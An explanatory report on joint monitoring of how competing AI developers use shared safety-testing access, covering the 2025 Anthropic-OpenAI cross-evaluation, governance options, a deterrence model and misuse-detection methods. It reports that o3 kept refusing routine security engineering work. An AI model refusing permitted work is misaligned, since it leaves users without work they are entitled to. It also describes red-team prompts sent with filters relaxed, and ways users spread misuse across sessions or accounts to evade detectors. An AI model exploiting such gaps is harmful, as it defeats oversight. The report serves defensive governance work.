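# Joint monitoring of how competing AI developers use shared safety-related access

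## What AI developers share and what it means to track its use

AI developers sometimes let a competitor test their models for safety. The model's owner gives the competitor an account and may switch off some filters that would interfere with the tests. The competitor's researchers then send the model thousands of prompts and study how it behaves. The owner gets a second opinion from people who build similar products and know where to look for problems. But the competitor also receives many of the model's answers, and the owner wants to know that the competitor uses them only for the safety test.

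One proposal is joint monitoring, in which two or more developers together, or a third party acting for them, track how shared safety-related access is used. No one has publicly demonstrated a full scheme. So far there are only proposals, some partial technical tests and a few related practices that could form part of one.

In this report, shared access means the use of a model, computing power or an evaluation tool that one organisation (the supplier) grants to another (the recipient) for a stated safety purpose. End use means what the recipient actually does with the access and its outputs, as opposed to what it said it would do.

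In one well-documented case, in June and early July 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, and OpenAI (2025) published its own half the same day. Both companies used an application programming interface (API), which lets one organisation's software send requests to another's model, and both relaxed some safety filters for the other's tests.

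In September 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described a more formal arrangement, citing The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Under a legally binding agreement, the companies would give each other API access to their commercial models and promise not to retain the data they gathered. The deal seems to have fallen through. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that the companies dropped it at the contract stage for unknown reasons, though he relies on a podcast's summary of other people's reporting. The promise about data would have been hard to check, because a supplier can count the answers it sends out but cannot see from its own servers whether the other company deleted them.

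### What changes hands

Besides access to models, developers share evaluation tools and computing power.

An evaluation tool is test material or testing software, such as a set of scenarios, a bank of prompts or a program that plays the part of a user. Around the time of the 2025 exercise, Anthropic was releasing several of its own for other developers to use, including an automated agent that questions another model at length. The most obvious abuse is to train a model on the test so that it passes. A leak could do more harm, because collections of adversarial prompts could help an attacker build better attacks (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). Once a recipient has downloaded a tool, the supplier can't see how it is used, but a tool that runs on the supplier's own servers leaves a record of its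 use, much as a model behind an API does.

Shared access can include computing power, because serious testing needs a lot of it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's November 2026 terms for Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The terms include "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing". Apollo doesn't compete with OpenAI, but a supplier that lent machines to a competitor would also have to worry that the competitor might use them to train a model. Afterwards, the supplier may have little more than a record of the hours used.

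Charnock and colleagues divide model access into black-box access (sending prompts and receiving outputs), grey-box access (a partial view of the model's internals) and white-box access (a full view of the internals, with the ability to alter them). Possessing the model's weights goes further than any of these. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run it. Monitoring requires slightly finer distinctions between levels of access.

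| Step | What the recipient can do | What the supplier can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API use | Send prompts and read answers | Account, time, volume, every prompt and answer |
| API use with safeguards relaxed | The same, with some filters off, or with a version of the model that never had training to refuse | The same, but its misuse alarms mean less |
| API use with a partial view inside | Read the probabilities behind each word and some internal signals; retrain the model on the recipient's own data | The same, plus which internals the recipient requested and what data it uploaded |
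| Full inspection on the supplier's machines | Read and alter all internal signals while the weights stay put | Who connected, which files they opened, which operations they ran |
| Possession of the weights | Run, copy and alter the model anywhere | Nothing after the handover |

The 2025 exercise belongs in the second row. Anthropic's automated tester, playing a series of invented users, asked OpenAI's models for help with improvised bombs, spyware and attacks on dams. A supplier would normally treat such prompts as a warning, but an invited tester is expected to send them. The supplier can still store every word, but it has lost its simplest way of telling good conduct from bad. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a model without refusal training to help with a cyberattack. They call this an extreme case and think that ordinary precautions would probably contain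 the security risks: accounts that expire, permissions no wider than the task, and audit trails of who connected and what they did.

Two recipients in the same row can receive different information. OpenAI's report on the exercise includes passages of Claude Opus 4's step-by-step reasoning, while Anthropic could not run any test that depended on the private reasoning text of OpenAI's models. Both companies had public API access with relaxed filters, so a reader of the agreement might have called the terms equal.

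Access listed further down the table tells the recipient about the model's construction as well as its behaviour. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture from the probabilities alone. Sources also differ on what counts as *white-box* access. Charnock and colleagues use the term for work that can be done through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, lists the weights themselves among the things that white-box access includes. The difference matters for monitoring because a monitor can log use on the supplier's machines but not on the recipient's.

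### Lending the tool and keeping the model

Under structured access, a developer can grant access to a model on certain conditions and monitor whether users keep to them. Shevlane (2022) set out the idea in *Structured Access*, when most of the debate was about which models and papers to publish. He starts from the premise that a trained model is both information, which people can copy and share, and a tool, which people can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information.

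Shevlane argues that a developer cannot control how a model is used by publishing only some of the information about it. Users need a certain amount of information to run the model at all, and once they have it, they can run it for any purpose. The developer also cannot take the information back later or stop one recipient from giving it to another.

Structured access needs two sorts of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering the model or building a copy to escape the use controls. Shevlane's early example is GPT-3, a language model that customers could reach only through OpenAI's servers. OpenAI sorted proposed uses into those it considered safe, those it banned and those it would judge case by case. It could watch the traffic and block customers who broke the rules. Shevlane writes that a developer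 cannot directly monitor the use of a copy on the user's own hardware.

He was thinking of ordinary customers and worried mostly about harm to the public. A rival developer poses a harder problem because it has the staff to reproduce a model and a commercial reason to try.

### Who, what and why

A monitor of shared access has three things to find out: who is using it, what they are doing, and why.

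Identity is the easiest part to track. In a know-your-customer check, the supplier verifies who a user is and who controls it before granting access, much as banks have long done. The check matters even between two companies with a signed contract, because a large developer has many teams and the supplier will want to know whether the safety researchers named in the contract are the only people with the password.

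The supplier tracks activity through the usage record, which stores details of access such as the account, time, volume, prompts, outputs or hours of computing. Because the full record is sensitive, a supplier that wants to alert others may prefer to share only an indicator, a piece of data that points to a suspect user or pattern. Examples include a payment card linked to dozens of accounts and an unusual prompt template.

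Purpose is different in kind, as one request from the 2025 tests shows. Anthropic's automated tester placed o3, an OpenAI model, in a simulated company and asked it to do routine security engineering, which involved reviewing a requirements document, checking out a branch of the code, and tightening controls on network access. The model kept refusing, which Bowman and colleagues cite as an example of excessive caution.

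If the model had complied, a researcher measuring refusals would just score the answer. Someone building a competing coding model might save it as a training example, a product team might compare it with their own model's attempt, and an engineer with a real network might use the code. The supplier's record would be identical in all four cases, because they differ only in what happens after the answer leaves the supplier's servers.

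Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is a standard technique that developers use on their own models, and Shevlane lists a method that uses it to disguise a model's design. He calls it model stealing when someone distills another developer's model without permission. Ehsan points out that any tester who can query a model can already collect the outputs needed to distill it.

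Volume alone won't distinguish someone testing a model from someone copying it, because an honest test can also require many answers. Anthropic's misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and another 250 of 80 turns. If the tested model took half the turns, it gave about 26,000 answers. This count doesn't show whether answers of that type would help a competitor much.

Shevlane suggests a quota on queries as a simple defence. But Charnock and colleagues observe that rate limits can keep evaluators from reaching statistically significant results, so a supplier that sets its rival's quota low enough to rule out distillation may also ruin the safety test it agreed to. This is a large part of the case for monitoring access instead of capping it.

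Usage records can sometimes reveal what a developer is using its access for. Shevlane imagines a company that gets API access to build a chatbot for mathematics questions. If it quietly turned the chatbot into something more general, the supplier could notice from the prompts, because the company had promised a narrow use. Misuse is harder to spot among safety testers, who promise to try whatever might go wrong, because almost any prompt fits that purpose. Safety-related prompts were among the uses at issue in the 2025 dispute over OpenAI's use of Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

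The supplier therefore needs other evidence of purpose, such as a test plan agreed in advance that it could compare with the prompts it receives. Published results also help a little. Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged findings before releasing them, to avoid misunderstandings, and a supplier could use such an exchange to account for many of the queries in its logs. To learn about copies, the supplier would still have to take the recipient's word or have someone inspect the recipient's operations.

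### What makes monitoring joint

A supplier that monitors its own API customers reads its own records, applies its own terms and closes accounts on its own authority. This is not joint monitoring, though it may be enough for most misuse. The supplier sees only the activity on its own servers. A recipient with safety access to three companies' models could send each a modest number of requests and alarm none of them, even if the combined traffic looked like a systematic collection effort.

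Monitoring becomes joint when the suppliers pool what they observe. They might swap indicators or give some of their records to a body that serves them all, such as the Frontier Model Forum (the industry's non-profit association) or a new organisation. Shevlane sketched a version of the second arrangement, a central platform that hosts models from many developers, with expert staff who decide how people may use each model and monitor whether they comply. He proposed it partly for research groups and companies that lack the capacity to run such controls themselves. Rival frontier developers have that capacity, but the platform could give them a view across several models at once. In exchange, they would have to let an outsider see a good deal of their business.

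Mutual testing complicates tracking because each company is both supplier and recipient. Each can record what the other sent but cannot see what the other kept, and pooling their logs would not show this. A third party with some right to examine both companies' internal use might be able to find out.

Audits examine a developer's own models and practices, which makes them different from tracking how developers use shared access, although there have been so many audits in late 2026 that the two are easy to confuse. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how OpenAI gave Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models, code and monitoring systems so they could assess whether its models behave and its safeguards work. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies that had signed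 a White House accord on AI agreed in December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The remit of these assessors is limited to whether a company has its own systems under control and does not cover how it used a competitor's systems.

Auditors also receive access. They hold accounts, read internal documents and, in Apollo's case, use the developer's computing power. Some work for several rival developers in turn, and Charnock and colleagues worry that these evaluators could inadvertently carry tacit knowledge about one company's systems to the next. An API log would not show this, because the evaluators would carry the knowledge in their memory.

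## Arguments about who should keep the records and act on them

Storing a recipient's requests does not by itself stop misuse. Somebody has to read the records, decide whether a use was improper and impose a penalty, and the recipient will want somebody else to hear its appeal. These jobs are more delicate between competitors than between a company and its ordinary customers, because a developer may learn something useful from a rival's records and may gain from ruling against that rival.

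Five arrangements cover most of the possibilities. Some of the entries below come from related proposals, and the rest are inferences from who would hold the data.

| Arrangement | Who sees the raw records | Who decides that a use is improper | Who imposes the penalty | Where the recipient can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier monitors alone and reports | The supplier | The supplier | The supplier, by closing the account | To the supplier, or to a court if the contract allows it |
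| Two developers monitor each other | Each sees the requests that reach its own models | Each judges the other | Each can cut the other off | To an arbitrator, if the contract names one |
| An industry consortium pools indicators | Each supplier sees its own; the other members see indicators | Each member, or a committee of members | Members separately, or all at once | To a panel that the consortium would have to create |
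| An independent third party holds the records | The third party | The third party, using criteria agreed in advance | The suppliers, acting on its findings | To an arbitrator outside the third party |
| A government body holds the records | The agency, within its legal powers | The agency | The agency if the law allows, otherwise the suppliers | To a court or tribunal |

A supplier might want a right of appeal too, in case the monitor cleared a company that the supplier still suspected.

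### When developers do the monitoring themselves

By default, the supplier alone keeps the records and acts on them. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), regulations, standards and governance frameworks usually give the main responsibility for monitoring to the organisations that develop, provide or deploy a system, which use the operational data they can see. This division of responsibility is meant for failures and anomalies, but it also suits misuse. The supplier can act on its own records within minutes. It can also report its findings to other developers or a government, but they would have to trust its account unless it showed them the records.

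Advocates of "differential access" have described in some detail how a supplier could run such monitoring. They want developers of AI with strong hacking skills to give trustworthy defenders, such as security firms, better access than everyone else. For low-risk models, the developer would promote wide use and collect basic statistics. For riskier models, it would verify who the users are and track what they do. It would deny access to the most dangerous capabilities by default and make exceptions for only a few defenders, with background checks and detailed audit trails.

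Users who want the riskier models would opt in to closer monitoring. The developer would record the volume and timing of requests, the logins and access keys, and the content of the exchanges, including any tools the model asked to use. Volume and login data reveal little, but the content may include a client's data or a description of a security hole, so many defenders would prefer to keep it private. A rival that wants to test a model with its filters off could likewise give up some privacy in return for access.

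The weakness of this bargain, as its advocates acknowledge, is that customers like privacy, so a supplier can attract them by keeping fewer records or deleting them sooner. The pressure to do this is probably mild when one developer tests another's model, since a researcher who wants to know how Claude behaves can't test some other model instead. It should be stronger for computing power and evaluation tools, where one supplier's product can often replace another's. A common minimum standard would relieve the pressure, but suppliers would have to agree on it.

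The same advocates suggest that an outside body could vet applicants that compete with the supplier, because the supplier has a conflict of interest. Their suggestion covers only admission, but the conflict is at least as serious when a supplier decides whether to expel a competitor.

If two developers monitor each other, either can retaliate against an accusation by withdrawing the other's access. The cross-testing deal that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly came close to signing in 2026 would have put them in roughly this position. The risk of losing access discourages careless accusations, but it could also keep a company quiet when it has good evidence. The company might decide that a few thousand diverted answers matter less than its own testing programme, and no one outside the two companies would learn of them.

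### Handing the job to someone else

A consortium could look for patterns across companies. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar arrangement for a different problem, detecting AI systems that operate outside human control. They model it on the consortia that share fraud signals in financial services. Cloud companies and model providers would share indicators of anomalous activity but keep their proprietary data. Providers see odd patterns that they have no mandate to investigate, and the independent monitors who could investigate them lack the data. Bollinger and colleagues expect such a scheme to take years, as the financial ones did, but they think compulsory disclosure has little chance in the current political climate.

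One of the 14 people Bollinger and colleagues interviewed, a specialist in open-source intelligence, called voluntary sharing of AI safety data "deeply unlikely" because of companies' incentives and mutual mistrust. The researchers accept that regulation is the only realistic way to widen access to such data in the long run, so they recommend voluntary sharing as a first step without much confidence that it will go far. Developers may be more willing to share signs of copying, which threatens their revenue, than evidence of faults in their own systems.

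The consortium would also have to decide how members should use an indicator. A member that receives one can't see the conversations behind it. If every member closes the account because of one supplier's indicator, a mistake by that supplier cuts the account holder off from several models at once. Treating an indicator as a reason for each member to check its own records would be safer but slower. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, favours a dedicated organisation for sharing AI security information but leaves its membership criteria, tiers of access, fees and decision-making for others to work out.

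An independent third party could hold the full records, which would let it compare a recipient's use of several models without showing one supplier's logs to another. The conditions for independence in *Frontier AI Auditing* apply here with little change. Lead auditors would hold no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, staff who moved between auditors and developers would observe a cooling-off period, and payment would not depend on the result. Even then, an auditor may be lenient with a client because it hopes for more work. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors, and at its two highest levels of assurance it requires that someone other than the audited company pay them.

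Auditors should also avoid relying on any one client for much of their income. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that frontier AI may have too few companies for such a limit. A body that monitors shared access would have the same problem. If five developers split its costs equally, each would supply 20% of its budget.

Bollinger and colleagues propose funding their monitor mainly through philanthropy, with about $50 million for the first two or three years and a cap on any one funder's share. They warn that a monitor that runs on computing power from the labs cannot assess them independently. A monitor that kept its records on a supplier's servers would have a similar problem.

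The third party would also need clear rules for its own conduct. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an agreement that would state what the auditors may examine, how they may store and use it, and when the company may restrict or revoke their access. The company could correct factual errors and respond to draft findings. Its objections would go on record, and an arbitrator would settle any remaining disputes. A separate oversight body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for auditors of listed companies in the United States.

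That covers most of the table's row for an independent third party, except the penalty. The monitor Bollinger and colleagues describe has no binding powers. It could not compel a company to hand over records, and they say it would not have access to much of the most revealing evidence. A monitor of shared access could do more if contracts required each recipient to accept inspections as a condition of access and each supplier to act on the findings. Without the supplier's commitment, the monitor could only advise.

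A government body could have powers that no contract gives. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats government involvement as probably necessary at its highest level of assurance, for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. *AI Integrity* (2026), a proposal for protecting models against hidden backdoors, recommends that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a centre where frontier developers, data centre operators and national security agencies would share information. Each developer would then learn of attack patterns the others had seen. The centre in the US government's AI Action Plan would be narrower, serving the critical infrastructure sectors that use AI but not the companies that build it.

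The two centres would exchange warnings, and the developers would still decide how to respond. Neither centre would judge whether one developer had misused another's access. An agency that did judge such disputes would need legal power to demand records from the recipient as well as the supplier. Another reason developers might resist is that records collected to check on safety testing could interest other parts of the same government.

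### What it would take to deter misuse

A simple inspection game illustrates how these choices affect a recipient's incentives. The numbers are invented, and their units could stand for any measure of value.

Suppose a recipient diverts its access, meaning that it uses the access for something other than the agreed safety work. It gains G if nobody notices. The monitor catches it with probability d, in which case it gets no gain and loses P. Its expected gain from diversion is (1 − d)G − dP, which is negative when

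d > G / (G + P).

If G is 10 and P is 40, the threshold is 10/50, so the monitor must catch more than 20% of diversions for the expected loss from diverting to exceed the expected gain.

A monitor may also wrongly penalise an honest recipient, with probability f. That recipient expects to lose f times the penalty P, and will keep the access only if it is worth more than that. If f is 5% and P is 40, the access must be worth more than 2.

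Mistakes weaken deterrence too, because good behaviour no longer guarantees that a recipient will escape the penalty. It now prefers honest use only when

(d − f)P > (1 − d)G.

With the same numbers, the monitor has to catch more than 24% of diversions instead of 20%.

If diversion takes time, a monitor does not need a high chance of detecting it at each check. A monitor with a 5% chance of noticing it each month has about a 26% chance of noticing it within six months, if the monthly checks are independent. The risk of a false accusation accumulates in the same way, from 1% a month to about 6% over six months.

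#### How heavy is the penalty?

The simple game assumes that a recipient loses its gain when the monitor catches it. But a supplier that closes an account can't take back the answers the recipient has already copied. If a caught recipient keeps G, the threshold rises to G/P, or 25%, even without false accusations.

A penalty of 40 may also be far too high. A large developer that loses safety access to a rival's model loses some research and perhaps some reputation, but it still has its own model to sell. If the penalty P is only 5, the monitor has to catch more than 67% of diversions to deter them in the simple version of the game. If the recipient also keeps what it copied, even certain detection won't deter it, since it gains 10 and loses only 5.

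An independent evaluator's business depends on access, so losing it could close the evaluator down. The threat of losing access could therefore strongly deter an evaluator that has little use for stolen outputs, but barely deter a competitor that has a great deal of use for them.

Suppliers could make the penalty heavier through contractual damages, publicity or a joint decision to withdraw access to all their models. Raising P to 90 would lower the threshold in the simple game to 10%. But heavier penalties only work well if the monitor makes few mistakes, because its errors also expose honest recipients to them. With this penalty and the same 5% error rate, honest recipients would need a benefit of more than 4.5 to stay.

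#### Can anyone judge purpose?

The game also assumes that the monitor can tell diversion from honest testing. As the o3 example in the previous section showed, the supplier's record of a request can be identical in either case. If all the records looked alike, the monitor would accuse honest and dishonest recipients at the same rate. In the game, d would then equal f, the left side of the inequality would be zero, and no penalty, however large, would deter diversion.

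One expert interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said that defenders can observe AI agents' behaviour but can't detect their goals. Companies have more evidence of their intentions, including emails, budgets and employees who can answer questions, but a monitor needs access inside the recipient company to find it. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access close to an employee's, might be able to find it.

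Context can help an outside monitor recognise suspicious activity. Bollinger and colleagues give the example of a data backup, which is normal during office hours but suspicious at three in the morning if the data goes to an external server. A test plan could provide similar context for a rival's prompts. General searches for anything unusual are less promising. A security engineer told the same researchers that years of attempts to flag anomalous server or browser behaviour automatically had never really succeeded, and that human-written signatures of known threats had worked better.

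Suppliers could avoid part of the problem by writing rules about conduct. "Do not train any model on these outputs" and "delete them within 30 days" are easier to enforce than a ban on improper purposes, because an inspector knows what would count as a breach. Breaches may still be hard to find. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of audit. A second-level audit can miss undisclosed training runs altogether, a third-level audit would catch major ones, and only a fourth-level audit would catch relatively small ones. In January 2026 the proposal called the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. A run that distils a rival's answers into an existing model could be small enough to require a fourth-level audit. For now, an inspector would probably learn more from a whistleblower than from the recipient's computing records.

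#### Will the monitor keep looking?

So far d has been a fixed number, but the monitor chooses how closely to inspect. Suppose a close inspection costs a supplier 1 and catching a diversion saves it 20. Even if inspection never fails, it is worth the money only when the supplier thinks the chance of diversion is above 5%. After a few years without finding any diversion, the supplier will be tempted to stop inspecting, which will in turn tempt the recipient to divert. Fairness aside, this is a reason to use a third party with its own budget and a duty to inspect, since it will keep inspecting even when nobody seems to be cheating.

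If monitoring deters every recipient from misusing the access, every accusation is false. With 20 honest recipients and a false-positive rate of 5%, the monitor will wrongly accuse one on average. A monitor that trusts its past record of deterrence should therefore take appeals very seriously.

*Frontier AI Auditing* includes a safe harbour that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they follow disclosed rules. The testers would have to show that they complied, and someone could settle any dispute about this afterwards. Applying the safe harbour to shared access would reduce false accusations without requiring the monitor to judge anyone's intent. However, a dishonest recipient could keep collecting answers during a dispute. Temporarily limiting its requests might be a reasonable compromise.

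### What rivals could learn from the records

Usage records can reveal research plans. A developer's prompts show which dangers it is testing for and how. They may also hint at faults in its own models, since researchers tend to look elsewhere for problems they have already found in their own systems. A sudden interest in one capability could suggest what the developer is about to release. This is the main trade-secret argument against joint monitoring, and it is a good argument against any scheme in which rivals' staff read each other's raw logs.

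The objection has less force against monitoring in general, because the supplier sees the prompts anyway. Joint monitoring adds the risk that other companies will see them too, and most replies to the objection are ways to limit that added exposure.

One reply is that members of a consortium could share less by exchanging only indicators. Private set intersection would let two members find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. This protects research plans well, but it removes most of the context a monitor needs to judge purpose, so it works better for finding a suspicious account than for judging a known recipient.

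Another reply is to control who reads the records. Companies considering a merger often use "clean teams", whose members see the other side's confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. A supplier could let a few security staff read a rival's logs and keep those staff out of model development. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends clean teams for auditors, along with separate assessors for separate parts of a company's operations. The rival would still have to trust the supplier to maintain a separation that the rival can't inspect, and people in the industry often change employers.

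A third party could keep the logs away from competitors' staff, but it would hold several companies' secrets in one place. Its staff could also carry knowledge from one company to another. Bollinger and colleagues expect a central monitor to attract spies and companies seeking competitive intelligence, and they want its security taken as seriously as that of the labs it monitors.

A third party would protect testers' prompts better than a supplier acting alone. Testers have reason to hide their prompts from the company under test, which could otherwise train its model to pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* asks for secure environments where the company can't observe the tests, and for a promise from the company not to view, keep or train on test inputs and outputs without the auditors' consent. A supplier that checks for misuse by reading every prompt would break both conditions. If a third party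 held the records, it could look for signs of copying while the supplier saw only its conclusions. This is probably the best argument for having someone other than the supplier keep the records of safety tests that a developer might want to game.

### Whether monitoring would protect the largest firms

The other main objection is that joint monitoring would entrench the companies that run it. Large developers would write the rules, define improper use and decide which newcomers to admit. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which assesses companies against the promises they made in 2023, notes that a forum for sharing information about risks has to restrict who can join and what members do with the information. Such restrictions are sensible for security, but they also give incumbents a respectable reason to keep a competitor out.

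Costs would fall unevenly as well. *Frontier AI Auditing* roughly estimates that its most demanding audits, which include continuous access, would cost several million dollars a year. A full monitoring scheme need not cost that much, but even a fraction of that would be a noticeable expense for a start-up. False accusations would also hurt small recipients more. A large company can afford lawyers to contest a penalty, which lowers its effective value of f. A small company that has done nothing wrong may decide that the access isn't worth the risk and leave.

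A consortium could reduce these problems by scaling its fees to members' size and publishing its admission criteria. It could let people who don't work for any member decide on admission and expulsion, and it could delay any collective ban until the recipient has had a chance to appeal. *AI Security Priorities* argues that a sharing body needs clear governance and transparent decisions to be credible enough for frontier companies to keep taking part. Smaller companies would have even more reason to insist on both.

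Defenders of joint monitoring can also argue that it would help little-known labs get access. At present a supplier that relaxes its filters for a tester has to rely largely on what it knows about that tester, which favours established companies. A lab that agreed to independent monitoring could offer the supplier some assurance that doesn't depend on reputation. But the lab would benefit only if suppliers had to admit anyone who met the published conditions. Otherwise it might pay for the monitoring and still be refused access.

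## Technical tests of spotting misuse and matching records privately

Under any of these arrangements, a monitor has to recognise misuse in usage records. If it serves several suppliers, it also has to compare their records without revealing their secrets. Researchers have tested methods for both tasks, mostly for other uses, and none of the tests involved competitors tracking each other's safety-related access.

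### Adding up evidence across sessions

Requests that look harmless individually can add up to misuse across sessions or suppliers. Many detectors miss this because they check one conversation at a time. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested a detector that instead keeps a running inventory for each user.

Experts first list capabilities, meaning concrete things a user could take away from a conversation, and group them by the attack they would serve. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and produces a row with a 1 for each capability they contained and a 0 for each of the others. Magnet then merges the rows so that a 1 never changes back to 0.

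Suppose an attack has four components. A session that delivers the first gives the row 1000, and a later session that delivers the third gives 0010. The user's inventory is now 1010. If the threshold is half the components, Magnet flags the user. Neither a hundred repeats of the first session nor a hundred harmless conversations would have changed the inventory.

Magnet ignores the user's messages because people can make almost any request look innocent, while the answers show what they actually obtained. This means the detector doesn't have to guess at intent. But it wouldn't help much with an invited safety tester, whose honest work would quickly fill the inventory.

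The evaluation used 336 scenarios. Isak and Dressman took the harmless material from WildChat-1M, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and from failed attack attempts. They compared Magnet with a detector that judged each session separately and with one that picked the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and judged them together. In the table, recall is the share of attacks a detector caught, precision is the share of its flags that were right, and F1 combines the two. The counts are reconstructed on the assumption that the set held 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases, which fits the published percentages.

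| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless cases flagged | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 75 | 3 | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 121 | 7 | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 126 | 6 | 75.0% | about 95% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from looking across sessions at all. Magnet's lead over the 20-message detector is about five attacks, which could easily be chance.

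A second test supports Magnet somewhat more. Isak and Dressman took 100 attacks and padded each history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, the 20-message detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. But the 20-message detector's recall was 71% with 15 copies, so these figures are noisy. Padding the histories with harmless sessions made little difference to any detector, although Isak and Dressman claim in their introduction that it weakened the 20-message one.

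Isak and Dressman tested the Magnet detector only on phishing and incendiary devices, and it can find only attacks that experts have already broken into components. It follows a single user ID at one supplier, on the assumption that the user doesn't spread the work over several accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest that later research could link accounts through payment details, device fingerprints, login tokens and internet addresses.

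In principle, two suppliers could merge their inventories in the same way. If one had recorded three of an attack's eight components and the other three different ones, neither would reach a threshold of half the components, but the merged row would contain six. The rows contain no prompts, so exchanging them would expose less than exchanging logs. Isak and Dressman did not try this. The suppliers would first have to agree on a common list of capabilities.

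### What a second supplier's flag is worth

Magnet wrongly flagged six of 168 harmless cases, and attacks make up a far smaller share of real traffic than of a balanced test set. If one user in a thousand were a violator and Magnet performed as it did in the test, only about 2% of its flags would be right.

Pooling can help a great deal with this problem. In an invented example, two suppliers serve the same 1,000,000 account holders, of whom 1,000 break the rules at both. Each supplier's detector catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of honest users.

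One supplier alone flags 900 violators and 9,990 honest users, so about 8% of its 10,890 flags are correct. Two suppliers could instead act only on accounts that both have flagged. If their detectors make mistakes independently, the second supplier also flags 90% of the 900 violators, or 810, and 1% of the 9,990 honest users, or about 100. Of the roughly 910 accounts with two flags, about 89% belong to violators.

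Calculating with odds gives the same result. Before any flag, the odds that an account belongs to a violator are 1 to 999. A violator is 90 times as likely as an honest user to get a flag, so each independent flag multiplies the odds by 90. One flag makes them 90 to 999, and two make them 8,100 to 999, or about 8 to 1.

This gain disappears entirely if one supplier copies the other's flag. The second flag then always follows the first, for honest users and violators alike, so it doesn't change the odds that an account is a violator. The suppliers would have 10,890 accounts with two flags each, and still only about 8% of those accounts would be violators, though the suppliers might feel much surer.

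| Rule for acting | Violators | Honest users | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier's flag | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| A flag from either supplier | 990 | 19,880 | 5% |
| Flags from both, independent | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| Flags from both, one copied | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Flags from both, a tenth of the wrong ones with a shared cause | 810 | 1,080 | 43% |

The last row is probably closer to what suppliers would see. Two detectors can make the same mistake without any copying, because the same innocent behaviour sets off both. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found that Anthropic's misuse classifiers often flagged harmless programming questions about security or networking. Another company's classifiers might well flag the same programmer. If one supplier flags a tenth of the honest users flagged by the other, for the same reason, the share of double flags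 that are correct falls from 89% to 43%.

Suppliers can at least avoid copying each other's conclusions. Each could judge an account before it learns what the other concluded, and they could label each indicator with who found it and whether anyone else has confirmed it from their own records. The same precautions would apply to pooled detection of model copying. They would not help with a violator who misuses only one supplier's model, since the other supplier would have nothing to find.

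The arithmetic changes again for shared safety access, where a supplier might have 20 known recipients instead of a million customers. If one of the 20 diverts its access and the detector has the same error rates, a single flag is right about 83% of the time. But those error rates are far too low for this setting, because honest testers routinely send alarming prompts. If the detector wrongly flagged half of the honest testers, a flag would be right only about 9% of the time. A second supplier's detector would probably wrongly flag the same prompts. Pooled flags therefore look more useful for finding a recipient's undeclared accounts among ordinary customers than for judging what a declared tester is doing.

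### Matching lists without showing them

Before two suppliers can count flags, they need to know whether they flagged the same customer. They could exchange lists of payment cards or email addresses, but each would then learn about its rival's customers whom it had no reason to suspect. Scrambling every entry with the same public formula adds little protection, because either side could scramble a guessed email address and check whether the result was on the other's list.

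Private set intersection adds a secret on each side. In one classic version, each supplier picks a secret exponent. The suppliers also agree on a public method for turning an entry into a number and on a modulus. They divide every result by the modulus and keep only the remainder.

In a toy example, the modulus is 23. Supplier A has the secret exponent 3, and supplier B has 5. Both have flagged a customer whose card number is coded as 4. A has also flagged a customer coded as 9, and B has flagged one coded as 7.

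1. A raises its codes to the power of 3. For the shared customer, 4³ is 64, which leaves 18 after division by 23. For the other, 9³ is 729, which leaves 16. A sends 18 and 16 to B.
2. B raises these to the power of 5 and returns the remainders in the same order. The 18 becomes 3 and the 16 becomes 6.
3. B raises its own codes to the power of 5. Its 4 becomes 12 and its 7 becomes 17. B sends 12 and 17 to A.
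4. A raises these to the power of 3. The 12 becomes 3 and the 17 becomes 14.
5. A compares its own results, 3 and 6, with B's, 3 and 14. The 3 appears in both, and A knows that its own 3 came from the customer coded 4.

The method works because the order of the exponents doesn't matter. Raising 4 to the power of 3 and then 5 gives the same remainder as raising it to 5 and then 3, since both amount to 4¹⁵. A's unshared 9 becomes 6, which matches nothing. B sees only 16 and 6, and cannot work back to 9 without A's exponent.

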